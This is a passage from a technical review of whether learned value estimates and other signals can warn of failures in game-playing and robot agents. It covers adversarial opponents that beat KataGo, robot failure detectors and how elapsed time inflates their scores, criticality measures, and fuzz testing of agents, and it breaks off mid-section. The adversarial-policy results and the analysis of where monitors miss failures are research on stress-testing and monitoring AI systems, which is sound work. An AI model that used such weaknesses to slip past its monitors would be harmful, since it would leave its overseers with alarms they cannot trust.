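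The same alarm could still score well in an evaluation. Some 40 to 50 moves before the end of the games it lost, KataGo's predictions became, on average, about as accurate as in ordinary play. An alarm that goes off 40 moves before the end looks like an early warning if the evaluation counts the lost game as the failure, but it comes at the last moment or too late if the failure is the capture that decided the game.

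The opponent's win estimate changed much more slowly and was less confident. Its network was trained on games against KataGo, many of which ended in this kind of capture, whereas KataGo was trained on games against itself, where such rings are rare. This fits the idea that KataGo lacked relevant examples, though the two networks differed in other ways.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. This training worked against the original opponent, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it began to win again. Every network in the table except the first had trained on ring positions.

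| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Trained opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The figures for December 2023 come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The win rates do not show that KataGo's defences got worse after May 2023, because the researchers trained a new opponent for each later network, and some of these opponents may have been better.

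Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the developers' defence and two others. In one of the others, they trained KataGo against an opponent, trained the opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final network could beat all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The rings that successive opponents used looked much alike to people, who found them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to handle each variation almost separately.

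The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo and the other strong programs with this weakness all used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The program was just short of superhuman strength, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and it also lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would create.

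In August 2026, KataGo's main training run switched to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. The developers do not discuss the ring positions in their announcements. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the switch has solved the problem, but the new networks differ from it in size and training. Only a test against newly trained opponents would show whether the problem remains.

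These win rates describe the worst cases that determined researchers could find, not how often KataGo misjudges an ordinary game, where its estimates are good enough for professionals to use in analysis. But the errors are worrying for anyone who wants to use a critic as an alarm, because they were large, confident and concentrated in one family of positions that amateurs judge correctly. Measuring a critic's average accuracy would not reveal this pattern.

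### Whether value falls when a robot makes a mistake

Most robots don't face opponents trained against them, so ordinary mistakes are a fairer test there. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that use a robot's camera images and instructions to rate how well the task is going. Developers use these ratings as rewards, to choose training data and to detect failures. These networks differ somewhat from the critics in earlier sections, since most rate other robots' work and many rate progress rather than expected return.

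The test covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world, with 2,792 recordings. People operated the robots by remote control. In some recordings they made a mistake and then carried on, fixed it, or tried and failed to fix it. Annotators marked when each mistake began.

Liu and colleagues test whether the largest decline in value coincides with the mistake. They sample the value five times a second, ignore small reversals and find the largest decline. They take the peak just before it as the predicted start of the mistake. The error is the time between the predicted and true starts, divided by the recording's length. If a mistake begins 20 seconds into a one-minute recording and the largest decline begins at 38 seconds, the error is 30%.

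A separate measure checks whether the value moves in the right direction at each stage of a recording. The value should fall during the mistake and should not rise overall if the robot carries on without fixing it. During an attempted repair, the value should rise, then keep rising if the repair works or fall if it doesn't. A recording counts as correct only if the value moves as it should at every stage.

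The table shows scores for a few of the models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 are general-purpose models, while Flora and Robo-Dopamine were built for robotics. Robo-Dopamine also received one demonstration of each task.

| Model | Tracking progress | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.97 | 12.77 |
| Flora | 81.44 | 15.60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.15 | 4.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.86 | −2.17 |
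| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 59.36 | 17.30 |

On both the progress score and the failure score, 0 is roughly what random values would get and 100 is perfect. The progress score measures how well the values put the moments of successful recordings in order, including when the recording runs backwards. The failure score averages the two measures above after rescaling them. GPT-6.1 Sol's average timing error was 29.9% of the recording, against about 32% for random values, which rescales to 6.5 points. It got all the stages right 32.5% of the time, against about 16.7% for random values, which rescales to 19 points. Its failure score is therefore about 12.8.

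A timing error of 29.9% is about 18 seconds in a one-minute recording, which is far too imprecise to locate a mistake. Raising an alarm live would be even harder, because the largest fall can't be identified until the end.

GPT-6.1 Sol's value kept rising in 89% of successful repairs but fell in only 48% of failed ones. It fell during the original mistake in 54% to 66% of cases, depending on what happened next. When the robot carried on without fixing the mistake, the value rose overall in more than half of cases. Flora's results were similar. These values respond to success much more reliably than to failure, but a low-value alarm needs them to fall reliably when something goes wrong.

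Part of the problem is that progress toward a goal differs from the probability of reaching it. If a robot drops one cup and then correctly places three others, a measure of progress can reasonably rise, but the predicted probability of completing the whole task should stay low until the robot picks up the dropped cup. A critic trained to predict that probability from many runs of the same task might do much better than models that had seen one demonstration or none.

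Value did detect failure well at the end of a recording. Liu and colleagues compared the average value over the last 2% of each successful recording with that of each unsuccessful recording of the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora both gave the successful recording the higher value in about 90% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is useful for sorting finished runs, for example to choose training data, but it gives a supervisor almost no time to intervene.

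### Warning signs that do not use value

A warning sign can be based on whether the robot's situation is familiar, rather than on the critic's estimates. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, which combines a check for familiarity with a measure of how uncertain the robot's actions are. FIPER is designed for robots that learn by imitation, which may not have a critic.

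To detect unfamiliar observations, FIPER uses two networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change. The second, $f$, learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation $o$ is the distance between their outputs:

$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

The outputs of $g$ have no meaning, so $f$ can only match them on inputs like those it was trained on. A large distance between the two outputs therefore suggests that the observation is unlike those in the successful runs. Both networks receive the robot's internal summary of the camera images, which makes the score less sensitive to changes that don't affect the robot's behaviour.

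FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many possible plans for the next few moments and calculating their entropy. Entropy is high when the plans scatter in every direction, but low when some pass clearly to the left of an obstacle and the rest clearly to the right. A simple measure of spread would not work because it would also be high in the second case, when the robot may just have two good routes.

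FIPER sounds an alarm only when both scores stay high over a short period, because new wallpaper may be unfamiliar but harmless, and the robot may hesitate briefly in a run that goes well. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs alone, so developers don't need to collect failed ones. If new runs resemble those used for calibration, the method limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm.

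FIPER can miss failures when a robot is confidently wrong. If the robot sees something unfamiliar but all its plans agree on the same bad action, FIPER raises no alarm because its second condition, disagreement among the plans, isn't met.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents other monitors that detect inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress, also without examples of failure. A robot that keeps changing its plan for the same few seconds may be in trouble. The progress check is needed for a robot that consistently repeats a useless movement.

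MIND, the method in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), uses failed runs. It breaks the policy's internal activity into features that often correspond to something nameable, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" is active without "gripper near the bowl", the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early. On one policy, MIND achieved an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

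MIND learns partly from lateness, because its training data can label a failed run as failing from the moment it falls behind the pace of most successful runs. Lateness is a symptom of failure, but it also makes failure detectors easy to overrate.

### When elapsed time passes for early warning

Robot tests usually stop as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue until a time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed time will therefore flag every failure but only a minority of successes. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of failure detectors by comparing the detectors with a timer that uses no camera, sensor or action data.

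They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that an alarm flags and the share of successes that it leaves alone. Always sounding the alarm scores 50%, and so does never sounding it. The best score that any alarm based only on elapsed time can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \max_\tau \big[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\big]\Big)$$

where $F_S(\tau)$ is the share of successful runs that have ended by step $\tau$ and $F_F(\tau)$ is the share of failed runs that have ended by then. If 94% of successes are over at some step and every failure is still running, an alarm at that step scores 97%.

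That is almost exactly what happened in PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The clock flagged every failure and raised no alarm in 94.1% of successes. FIPER flagged 98.3% of failures but raised no alarm in only 44.1% of successes. The table compares the two on all five of FIPER's tasks. The time-weighted score is lower when alarms for failures come later.

| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
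|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66.1% | 72.6% | 54.2% | 51.1% |
| Stacking | 73.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| PushT | 71.2% | 97.1% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
| Pretzel | 85.0% | 85.0% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| PushChair | 96.9% | 100% | 83.6% | 83.3% |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four tasks, but its time-weighted score was never significantly better than FIPER's and was clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel. So FIPER provides some warning that a clock can't, but much less than its balanced accuracy suggests.

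A stricter test compares only runs still going at the same step, so elapsed time can't tell them apart. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was a little better than chance, at 54.7% on Sorting and 60.1% on Stacking. On PushT it was no better than chance at any of the points Li and colleagues checked.

The researchers confirmed the cause with 816 new runs of another robot policy, GR00T N1.7. Changing only the rule for when a run stops raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%. In a further 1,248 runs on two tasks, adding camera images to a detector that already had the robot's position, movements and actions raised its AUROC by 0.0035, far short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful improvement.

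Value estimates can also track elapsed time instead of progress, because the two usually increase together. Li and colleagues cite a study called RESCUE, in which a monitor that estimates progress detected failures with an AUROC of 0.979. The figure dropped to 0.637 when a control limited the comparison to early parts of the runs. In *RoboValue*, Liu and colleagues tested for the problem by playing successful recordings forwards and then backwards. A model called TOPReward-32B scored 94 out of 100 for ordering the moments of a normal recording but only 25 on this test, because its values tended to keep rising while the robot undid its work. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96 on the reversed recordings, so tracking elapsed time can't explain its poor results on real mistakes.

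## Whether flagged states come before losses in games

Losses are easier to study in games than on robots because the rules define a loss and an emulator can replay the game from any saved moment. Grushin and colleagues used both advantages in the most direct test so far of whether an agent's outputs can be used to predict a loss. They tested gaps between actions, not high or low state values. The evidence from games on low values is still limited to anecdotes, such as a Seaquest state that Rupprecht and colleagues generated, in which the submarine is close to losing.

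### True criticality

As the first section explained, Grushin and colleagues measure criticality by the drop in expected return when the agent acts at random. They call this true criticality:

$$c(t,n)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t]$$

The policy $\pi'(t,n)$ matches the agent's policy $\pi$, except that it acts at random for $n$ steps, starting at step $t$. True criticality has the same units as the reward. In Pong, a true criticality of 0.5 for $n=4$ means that four random moves would lower the agent's reward by about half a point on average.

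In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, a two-page account of the same project, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) replaced the agent's action with a random one rather than the one it rated worst, because the agent's ratings may be wrong. If the worst-rated action turns out to be harmless, the measure misses a real danger.

They also decided against variance, which Karino and colleagues favoured. Suppose an agent has 21 actions and picks one that earns 100. If the other 20 all earn −100, the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards instead range from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, the variance is about 3,667, yet taking a random action instead of the best one lowers the expected reward by only about half as much.

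The researchers trained two agents to play Pong and two to play the shooting game Beamrider. In each game, one agent learned with APE-X, a form of Q-learning, and the other with A3C, an actor-critic method. The Pong agents won almost every point. The Beamrider agents averaged about 7,000 points per game, which the researchers call an intermediate level.

To measure how much random actions at a given moment reduced the return, the researchers let the agent play up to that moment, saved the game and recorded the return over the next 459 steps. (With their discount factor of 0.99, any later reward counts for less than 1% of its full value.) They then reloaded the saved game, forced the agent to take $n$ random actions, let it play on and noted how much the return fell. They repeated this at least ten times, until they were 95% confident that the average was accurate to within 0.2. They tested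 $n$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 at 1,000 moments per agent, which took roughly a week of computing.

### Proxy criticality and the safety margin

Replays take too long for a live alarm, so the alarm needs a number that can be computed from what the agent's network already outputs. Grushin and colleagues call this number proxy criticality. For the APE-X agents, it is the action gap. A3C agents give each action a probability instead of a value, so for them the researchers used the largest log probability minus the smallest. If an agent picks its most likely action 90% of the time and its least likely action 0.1% of the time, this gap is $\ln(0.9/0.001)$, or about 6.8.

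The A3C measure shows how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others, not how much reward is at stake. It is useful only for agents whose preferences get stronger when the choice matters, which was not true of the language model that Shen and colleagues studied.

Proxy criticality agreed only loosely with true criticality. The A3C agent for Pong played almost perfectly but seemed to underestimate the importance of moments with a gap between 4 and 8, so an agent can play very well and still give poor warnings.

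Grushin and colleagues dealt with this by converting each gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can probably afford. For each gap $p$ and each number of random actions $n$, they estimated a limit $b(p,n)$ that true criticality stays below 95% of the time. People then choose a tolerance $\zeta$, the largest loss of return they are willing to accept, and the margin is

$$s(p,\zeta)=\max\{\,n : b(p,n')\le\zeta \ \text{ for every } n'\le n\,\}$$

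If the limits for a certain gap are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions, the margin is 2 when people tolerate a loss of 0.5 and 4 when they tolerate a loss of 1. The condition "for every $n'\le n$" is needed because more random actions do not always do more damage. The APE-X agent for Pong sometimes stayed off balance after the random actions had stopped and lost a second point, and in some cases 16 random actions were more likely to cause this than 32.

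The limits performed well on 200 held-out moments for each agent. True criticality should have exceeded the limit 5% of the time, and it did so at most 7% of the time. The margins are therefore a fairly reliable guide to the damage from random actions. But the researchers never sampled the last 32 steps of a game, and they dropped the 5% of samples with the largest gaps because these were too sparse. As a result, the tables contain little information about extreme gaps and none about the moments just before a game ends.

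### How often large gaps came before a loss

Grushin and colleagues then ran 100 games of Beamrider with each agent and looked at the moments before the agent lost its ship. They could not do the same in Pong because their agents rarely lost a point.

In 47% of cases, the A3C agent's gap one step before the loss was among the largest 5% of all its gaps. This is the recall quoted in the first section. For APE-X, the figure was 22%. These rates are 9.4 and 4.4 times what chance would give. With 100 games, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for A3C and eight for APE-X. The paper's abstract describes the 47% as a result for the smallest safety margins, but the experiment counted the largest gaps.

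Both results are clearly better than chance. The well-known 47% is evidence about an agent's preferences among actions, not about a gap in expected reward. Only the APE-X figure concerns action values, and it is less than half as high.

The safety margins reveal how early the warning came. The table gives the average margin at different times before the loss.

| Agent | Tolerated loss | Four steps before | Two steps before | One step before | All steps |
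|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 1 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 1 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the APE-X agent's margin four steps before a loss was 0.99, slightly above its whole-game average of 0.97, so it gave no early warning. The A3C agent's margin was already far below average at that point, 0.82 against 3.09, though it rose slightly before falling again. The researchers looked back only four steps, which is a fraction of a second in an Atari game. An automatic backup might be able to use such a short warning, but a person could not.

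The table also shows that the APE-X agent's margin at the lower tolerance was zero one step before the loss in all 100 games, so an alarm set to go off at zero would have gone off before every loss. Yet only 22% of these losses had a gap in the top 5%. Since a larger gap never gives a larger margin, the margin must also be zero for many gaps outside the top 5%. The alarm would therefore go off at more than 5% of all steps, but Grushin and colleagues do not report how many more.

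The reported results also omit precision, which depends on how often the agent loses. Suppose it loses once every 2,000 steps. Flagging 5% of those steps produces 100 flags, which on average catch 0.47 losses for the A3C agent, so about one flag in 213 comes just before a loss. For APE-X, it is about one in 455, and for random flags one in 2,000. A supervisor would have less to check if the flags came in clusters. If each alarm covered ten flagged steps in a row, about one A3C alarm in 21 would come just before a loss.

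Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the agent's losses. This would work only if a better action still existed one step before the loss and the supervisor knew what it was. There may be no such action when an enemy shot is about to hit the ship. The researchers could have checked whether one existed by reloading each lost game one step earlier and trying every action.

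### When the agent's own action causes the loss

The pedestrian example shows a more basic problem with using true criticality to find failures. For a car that always brakes when the pedestrian steps out, the true criticality of one random choice is 54, as calculated earlier. A car that never brakes has an expected return of −100, and one random choice raises it to −46. Its true criticality is therefore −54, which means the moment just before it kills someone has a lower true criticality than an empty road.

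Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality may be low when the agent is about to make a fatal mistake. True criticality is high only when disturbing the agent makes things worse, and disturbing it at that point may help. They considered comparing the agent with the best possible policy instead, but for most tasks nobody knows that policy.

They reply that the gap can still be large at such moments. The agent learned its preferences from many similar situations, where its chosen action was usually right and a wrong one lost a lot of reward. It therefore still strongly favours that action in the rare case where it is fatal. By their definition, a large gap at that moment is a false alarm, but it is one that a supervisor would want to receive.

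The Beamrider results partly support the argument that large gaps are a sign of risk, since they were much more common just before a loss than at other times. But 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's came without a gap in the top 5%. The argument also holds only if the agent has met similar dangers and learned that they matter, so it gives no reason to expect a large gap when a driving agent that has only met careful pedestrians encounters a distracted one.

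*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) suggests that the reply may hold in some games and not in others. The study compared the parts of the screen that influenced an agent with the parts that people looked at, using frames from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was more likely than usual to ignore what people looked at, and a network that ignores a hazard is unlikely to produce a larger gap because of it. In Pac-Man, the match was closer than usual, so the agent apparently took in the right objects and still chose badly.

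### Replacing actions at flagged steps

A more common way to test a warning sign is to interfere with the agent at the flagged steps and measure how much worse it does. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, introduced a widely used version in 2021. Their method learns to predict the result of a game from a recording and gives each step a weight in that prediction. To check the weights, they take the steps with the highest ones and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the game up to that run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and then let it finish the game normally. The score is

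$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where $l$ is the length of the run, $T$ is the length of the game, $d$ is the change in the final reward and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. If random actions during 1% of the game change the result by half the maximum, the score is about −3.9. A lower score is better, because it means that a short disturbance had a large effect.

EDGE scored best in Pong and two simulated contests between robots. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues forced a Pong agent to act randomly at the 30 steps that were most often important across its past wins. Its win rate fell by about 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when they used other methods to choose the steps.

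*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of interference. It trains a second network to decide, at every step, whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network learns to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the agent's average return the same. The steps it leaves alone count as critical. In Pong, these are mostly the moments when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle. Across ten games, the agent's return changed by about 5% on average when the network chose which actions to randomize.

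Their comparison is valuable because it includes both state values and gaps. One baseline, Value-max, ranks steps by state value. They took the absolute value of every score, so very negative state values also rank high, which makes this close to a test of extreme values. (They credit the baseline to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, although both groups used gaps.) The other baseline ranks steps by the gap between the best action value and the average. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell when it acted randomly at the 10% of steps each method ranked highest.

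| Steps chosen by | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Connect 4 | DouDizhu | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme state value | 0.4 | 14.8 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 77.3 |
| Best minus average | 36.2 | 28.9 | 22.6 | 25.2 | 72.0 |
| EDGE | 63.0 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 0.3 | 70.0 |
| StateMask | 84.9 | 35.9 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 83.0 |

In Pong, random actions at the steps with extreme values did almost no harm, probably because the value is highest after a good shot, when the ball is flying away and the agent's movements don't matter. Cheng and colleagues add that a value network tends to give similar outputs for many steps in a row, which makes it hard to pick out the important ones. The gap did better in three of the five games. Extreme values did slightly better in Connect 4 and StarCraft II, though the StarCraft II results varied too much between runs to tell which was better.

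The comparison somewhat favors gaps between action values over extreme values. Changing the agent's actions tests whether a method finds steps where actions matter, which is what a gap is meant to measure. In an unavoidable skid, random actions change almost nothing, so a method gets no credit for flagging the skid, even though someone is about to get hurt.

The table also has no row for steps chosen at random. Every method lowered the win rate in StarCraft II by at least 70 points, so random actions at almost any tenth of the steps might do similar damage there. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) applied a similar test to teams and included a comparison with random choice. It randomized the actions of the member each method ranked most important. In the largest task, a simulated battle with 27 units against 30, the existing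 methods, including StateMask, chose about as well as chance or worse, while the study's own method did better.

Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend StateMask to several agents that share what they learn about critical states. Using the same kind of test, they report that random actions at the flagged steps cut the reward in Pong by about 15%, compared with 12% for StateMask. These numbers may be unreliable, because the paper also reports an average score of 22.5 for its Pong agent, and the maximum in the standard game is 21.

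### Why a step can matter without a failure

None of these experiments measures how often the agent would have failed without interference. A Pong agent that never misses will still lose a point if someone makes it move randomly as the ball arrives. The test shows that the moment matters, but the agent would not have failed without the interference. Guo and colleagues even chose their 30 steps from games the agent had won.

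EDGE and StateMask also measure the size of a change in reward without recording whether the reward rose or fell. In the pedestrian example, the car that always brakes and the car that never brakes would both score 54. This avoids the negative score that true criticality gives the dangerous car, but it makes the two cars indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues add that a helpful change at one step and a harmful change at another can cancel out in the final reward, so their method may miss both.

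Methods that explain finished games can find the step that best predicts a loss, but that step may not have caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the paddle missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent had been caught out of position, which suggests that the mistake came earlier. EDGE also needs a recording of the whole game, so it can't warn of a loss during play.

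They came closer to studying failure when they tried to repair the agent. They took games it had lost, replayed each one ten times with random actions at the five most important consecutive steps, and saved any actions that led to a win. The agent then used those actions whenever it met nearly the same state. Its win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in one robot contest and 1.21 in the other. Cheng and colleagues instead retrained agents from the flagged steps onwards. This raised the Pong win rate by 1.87 points with StateMask, 1.47 with best minus average and 0.53 with extreme values. *RICE* (2024) also uses the steps that StateMask flags as starting points for further training.

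These gains show that some losses involved a correctable mistake at or after the flagged steps. They are weak evidence of how many losses did, because a saved action helps only if almost the same state comes up again, and retraining may improve the agent in other ways. A more informative test would count how many lost games a different action at the flagged steps could turn into wins, and compare that with the count for unflagged steps from the same games.

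### Learning which values come before a failure

An alarm can learn from examples what signals danger, rather than assuming that low values or large gaps do. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) ran trained agents thousands of times and labelled each run as safe or unsafe. They grouped states together if the agent valued each action about the same in all of them, then trained a classifier to predict an unsafe run from the groups the agent had visited so far.

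The tests used three simple simulations, with 1,000 new runs of each. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a run is unsafe if the cart strays too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and must not cross the left edge. In Highway, a car must avoid collisions in three lanes of traffic.

| Task | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms | Precision | Average warning |
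|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 90% | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 99% | 74 steps |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 47% | 3 steps |

The Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car results are far better than any from Beamrider, and elapsed time can't explain them, because every alarm came at an earlier step than the end of the shortest run. In Cart-Pole, the latest alarm came at step 105, and the shortest run lasted 118 steps. In Mountain-Car, the latest alarm came at step 38, and no run was shorter than 95 steps. The precision figures count whole runs instead of single steps, which makes them look better than the Beamrider figures. Failures were also common, with between 6% and 13% of runs unsafe.

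Action values carried information about upcoming failures in these tasks. But the classifier could use any pattern in them, so its success does not show that unsafe runs had especially low values or large gaps. It also needed hundreds of labelled failures from each agent, and people had to decide what counted as unsafe.

An agent's decisions can reveal problems that a game's score hides. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote safety rules for several Atari games and used the emulator to check whether agents followed them. The best available agents reliably followed very few of the rules, and every agent broke several critical ones. Giacobbe and Kroening made the agents safer by using the emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead and block actions that would break a rule. This method doesn't require a value estimate or a gap, but it requires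 a simulator that predicts exactly what will happen next.

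## Whether searching for low reward finds more failures than random testing

A simulator also lets testers choose where each run begins. If low reward is a sign of danger, testers who search for starting situations that earn little reward should find more failures than testers who choose them at random.

Most of these searches test the argument under favourable conditions because they use the total reward the agent collects in a run instead of a critic's estimate. In a simulator without randomness, that total equals the undiscounted value of the starting state under the agent's policy, so errors in the agent's estimates can't affect it.

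### MDPFuzz and its replication

Fuzzing is a common way to find bugs in software. A program makes many small changes to an input and records which versions cause a crash. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted the method to agents that make a sequence of decisions. Their program changes only the start of a run, such as the positions of the cars in a simulated town, and then lets the agent act. It works as follows:

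1. The program samples starting situations at random for two hours, runs the agent from each one and records the total reward.
2. It shifts each start slightly and runs the agent again. The change in total reward, divided by the size of the shift, is the start's sensitivity.
3. It picks a stored start, favouring sensitive ones, and changes it slightly.
4. It runs the agent from the changed start. If the agent crashes, the program saves that start as a failure.
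5. If the agent doesn't crash, the program stores the changed start when the total reward was lower than before or the run was novel. It then returns to step 3.

Suppose a car earns a total reward of 30 from one starting arrangement, and moving another car by a metre lowers this to 24. The program stores the new arrangement and may later move the other car again. Pang and colleagues argue that a low total reward "suggests a high risk of catastrophic failures", so a series of such changes should eventually lead to a crash.

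To judge novelty, MDPFuzz estimates how typical a run's sequence of states is, compared with earlier runs:

$$p(s_0)\prod_{t}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

One statistical model gives the densities for single states, and another gives the densities for pairs of successive states. A run counts as novel if the result is below a fixed threshold.

Pang and colleagues searched for 12 hours on each of five agents and found 598 crashes in total. For one driving agent in CARLA, the search averaged about 13 crashes an hour, whereas two hours of random sampling found only one crash. This comparison is rough because the sampling stage runs the agent twice for each start, and the study had no full random baseline. A version of the search without the novelty rule found fewer crashes.

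In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about novelty. They found severe bugs in the original code. In one task, the program stored the final state of each run instead of its starting state, so later runs could begin from a crash. With the bugs fixed, the version without novelty found more failures on three of the four tasks they reran.

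They then rewrote the method from scratch and gave each version 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The version without novelty found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more in CARLA. Both versions beat random testing on six tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land safely, all three methods did equally well. Failures were rarest there, at about 0.5% of starts.

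The replication is good evidence that the search as a whole beats random testing, but it doesn't show that low reward is the reason, because the search also reuses earlier starts and favours sensitive ones. Neither study tested a version that did both but ignored whether the reward fell, which would have isolated the effect of low reward.

### Twelve-hour searches on three tasks

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every search five times. They chose agents that seldom failed from random starts. The failure rates were 1.1% in Mountain Car, 1.6% in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and 7.2% in CARLA. The CARLA agent was Roach, the older driving agent that Jaeger and colleagues outscored.

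MDPFuzz, in a version updated after the replication, uses reward to guide its search. QDFuzz and CureFuzz do too, but QDFuzz also looks for varied behaviour and CureFuzz also looks for novelty. G-Model generates starting states with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. The table gives the average number of distinct failures, with the share of tests that failed in brackets.

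| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.8%) |

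Kang and colleagues credit MDPFuzz's lead largely to its speed. Speed helps explain why it beat slower methods such as CureFuzz, but not why it beat random testing, which completed more tests on every task. In Mountain Car, for example, random testing ran 627,000 tests and MDPFuzz ran 446,000. MDPFuzz beat random testing because a larger share of its tests failed. That share was 1.4 times as large in Mountain Car, 1.8 times in BipedalWalker and 2.3 times in CARLA. The CARLA figure is uncertain because MDPFuzz's count there varied greatly between repeats.

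Some of these failures involve no danger. In Mountain Car, the car fails if it takes more than 200 steps to climb the hill. In CARLA, a car fails if it collides or doesn't reach its destination in time, so a search could find many failures by finding traffic jams.

Many of the failures MDPFuzz found were also similar to each other. When the researchers grouped failed runs in CARLA by behaviour, MDPFuzz's runs fell into 2 groups on average and random testing's into about 6. In BipedalWalker, the figures were 13 and 16. A search that builds on earlier starts can keep returning to the same weakness. The variety of failures matters more than the number of crashes to a developer who wants to know all the ways an agent can fail.

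Retraining an agent on the failures that one search method found did not reliably reduce the failures that another method found. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on failures that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 42% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 31% more.

The researchers also trained classifiers to recognize the 25 steps before a fall. The classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate, even on failures found by a different search method. But the 25 steps ran up to the fall itself, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing a robot that was already toppling.

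### Searching for rare failures

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that finding even one failure is hard. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained four agents that each failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. The table gives averages over 20 repeats. In Humanoid, a simulated robot with 17 joints has to walk without falling.

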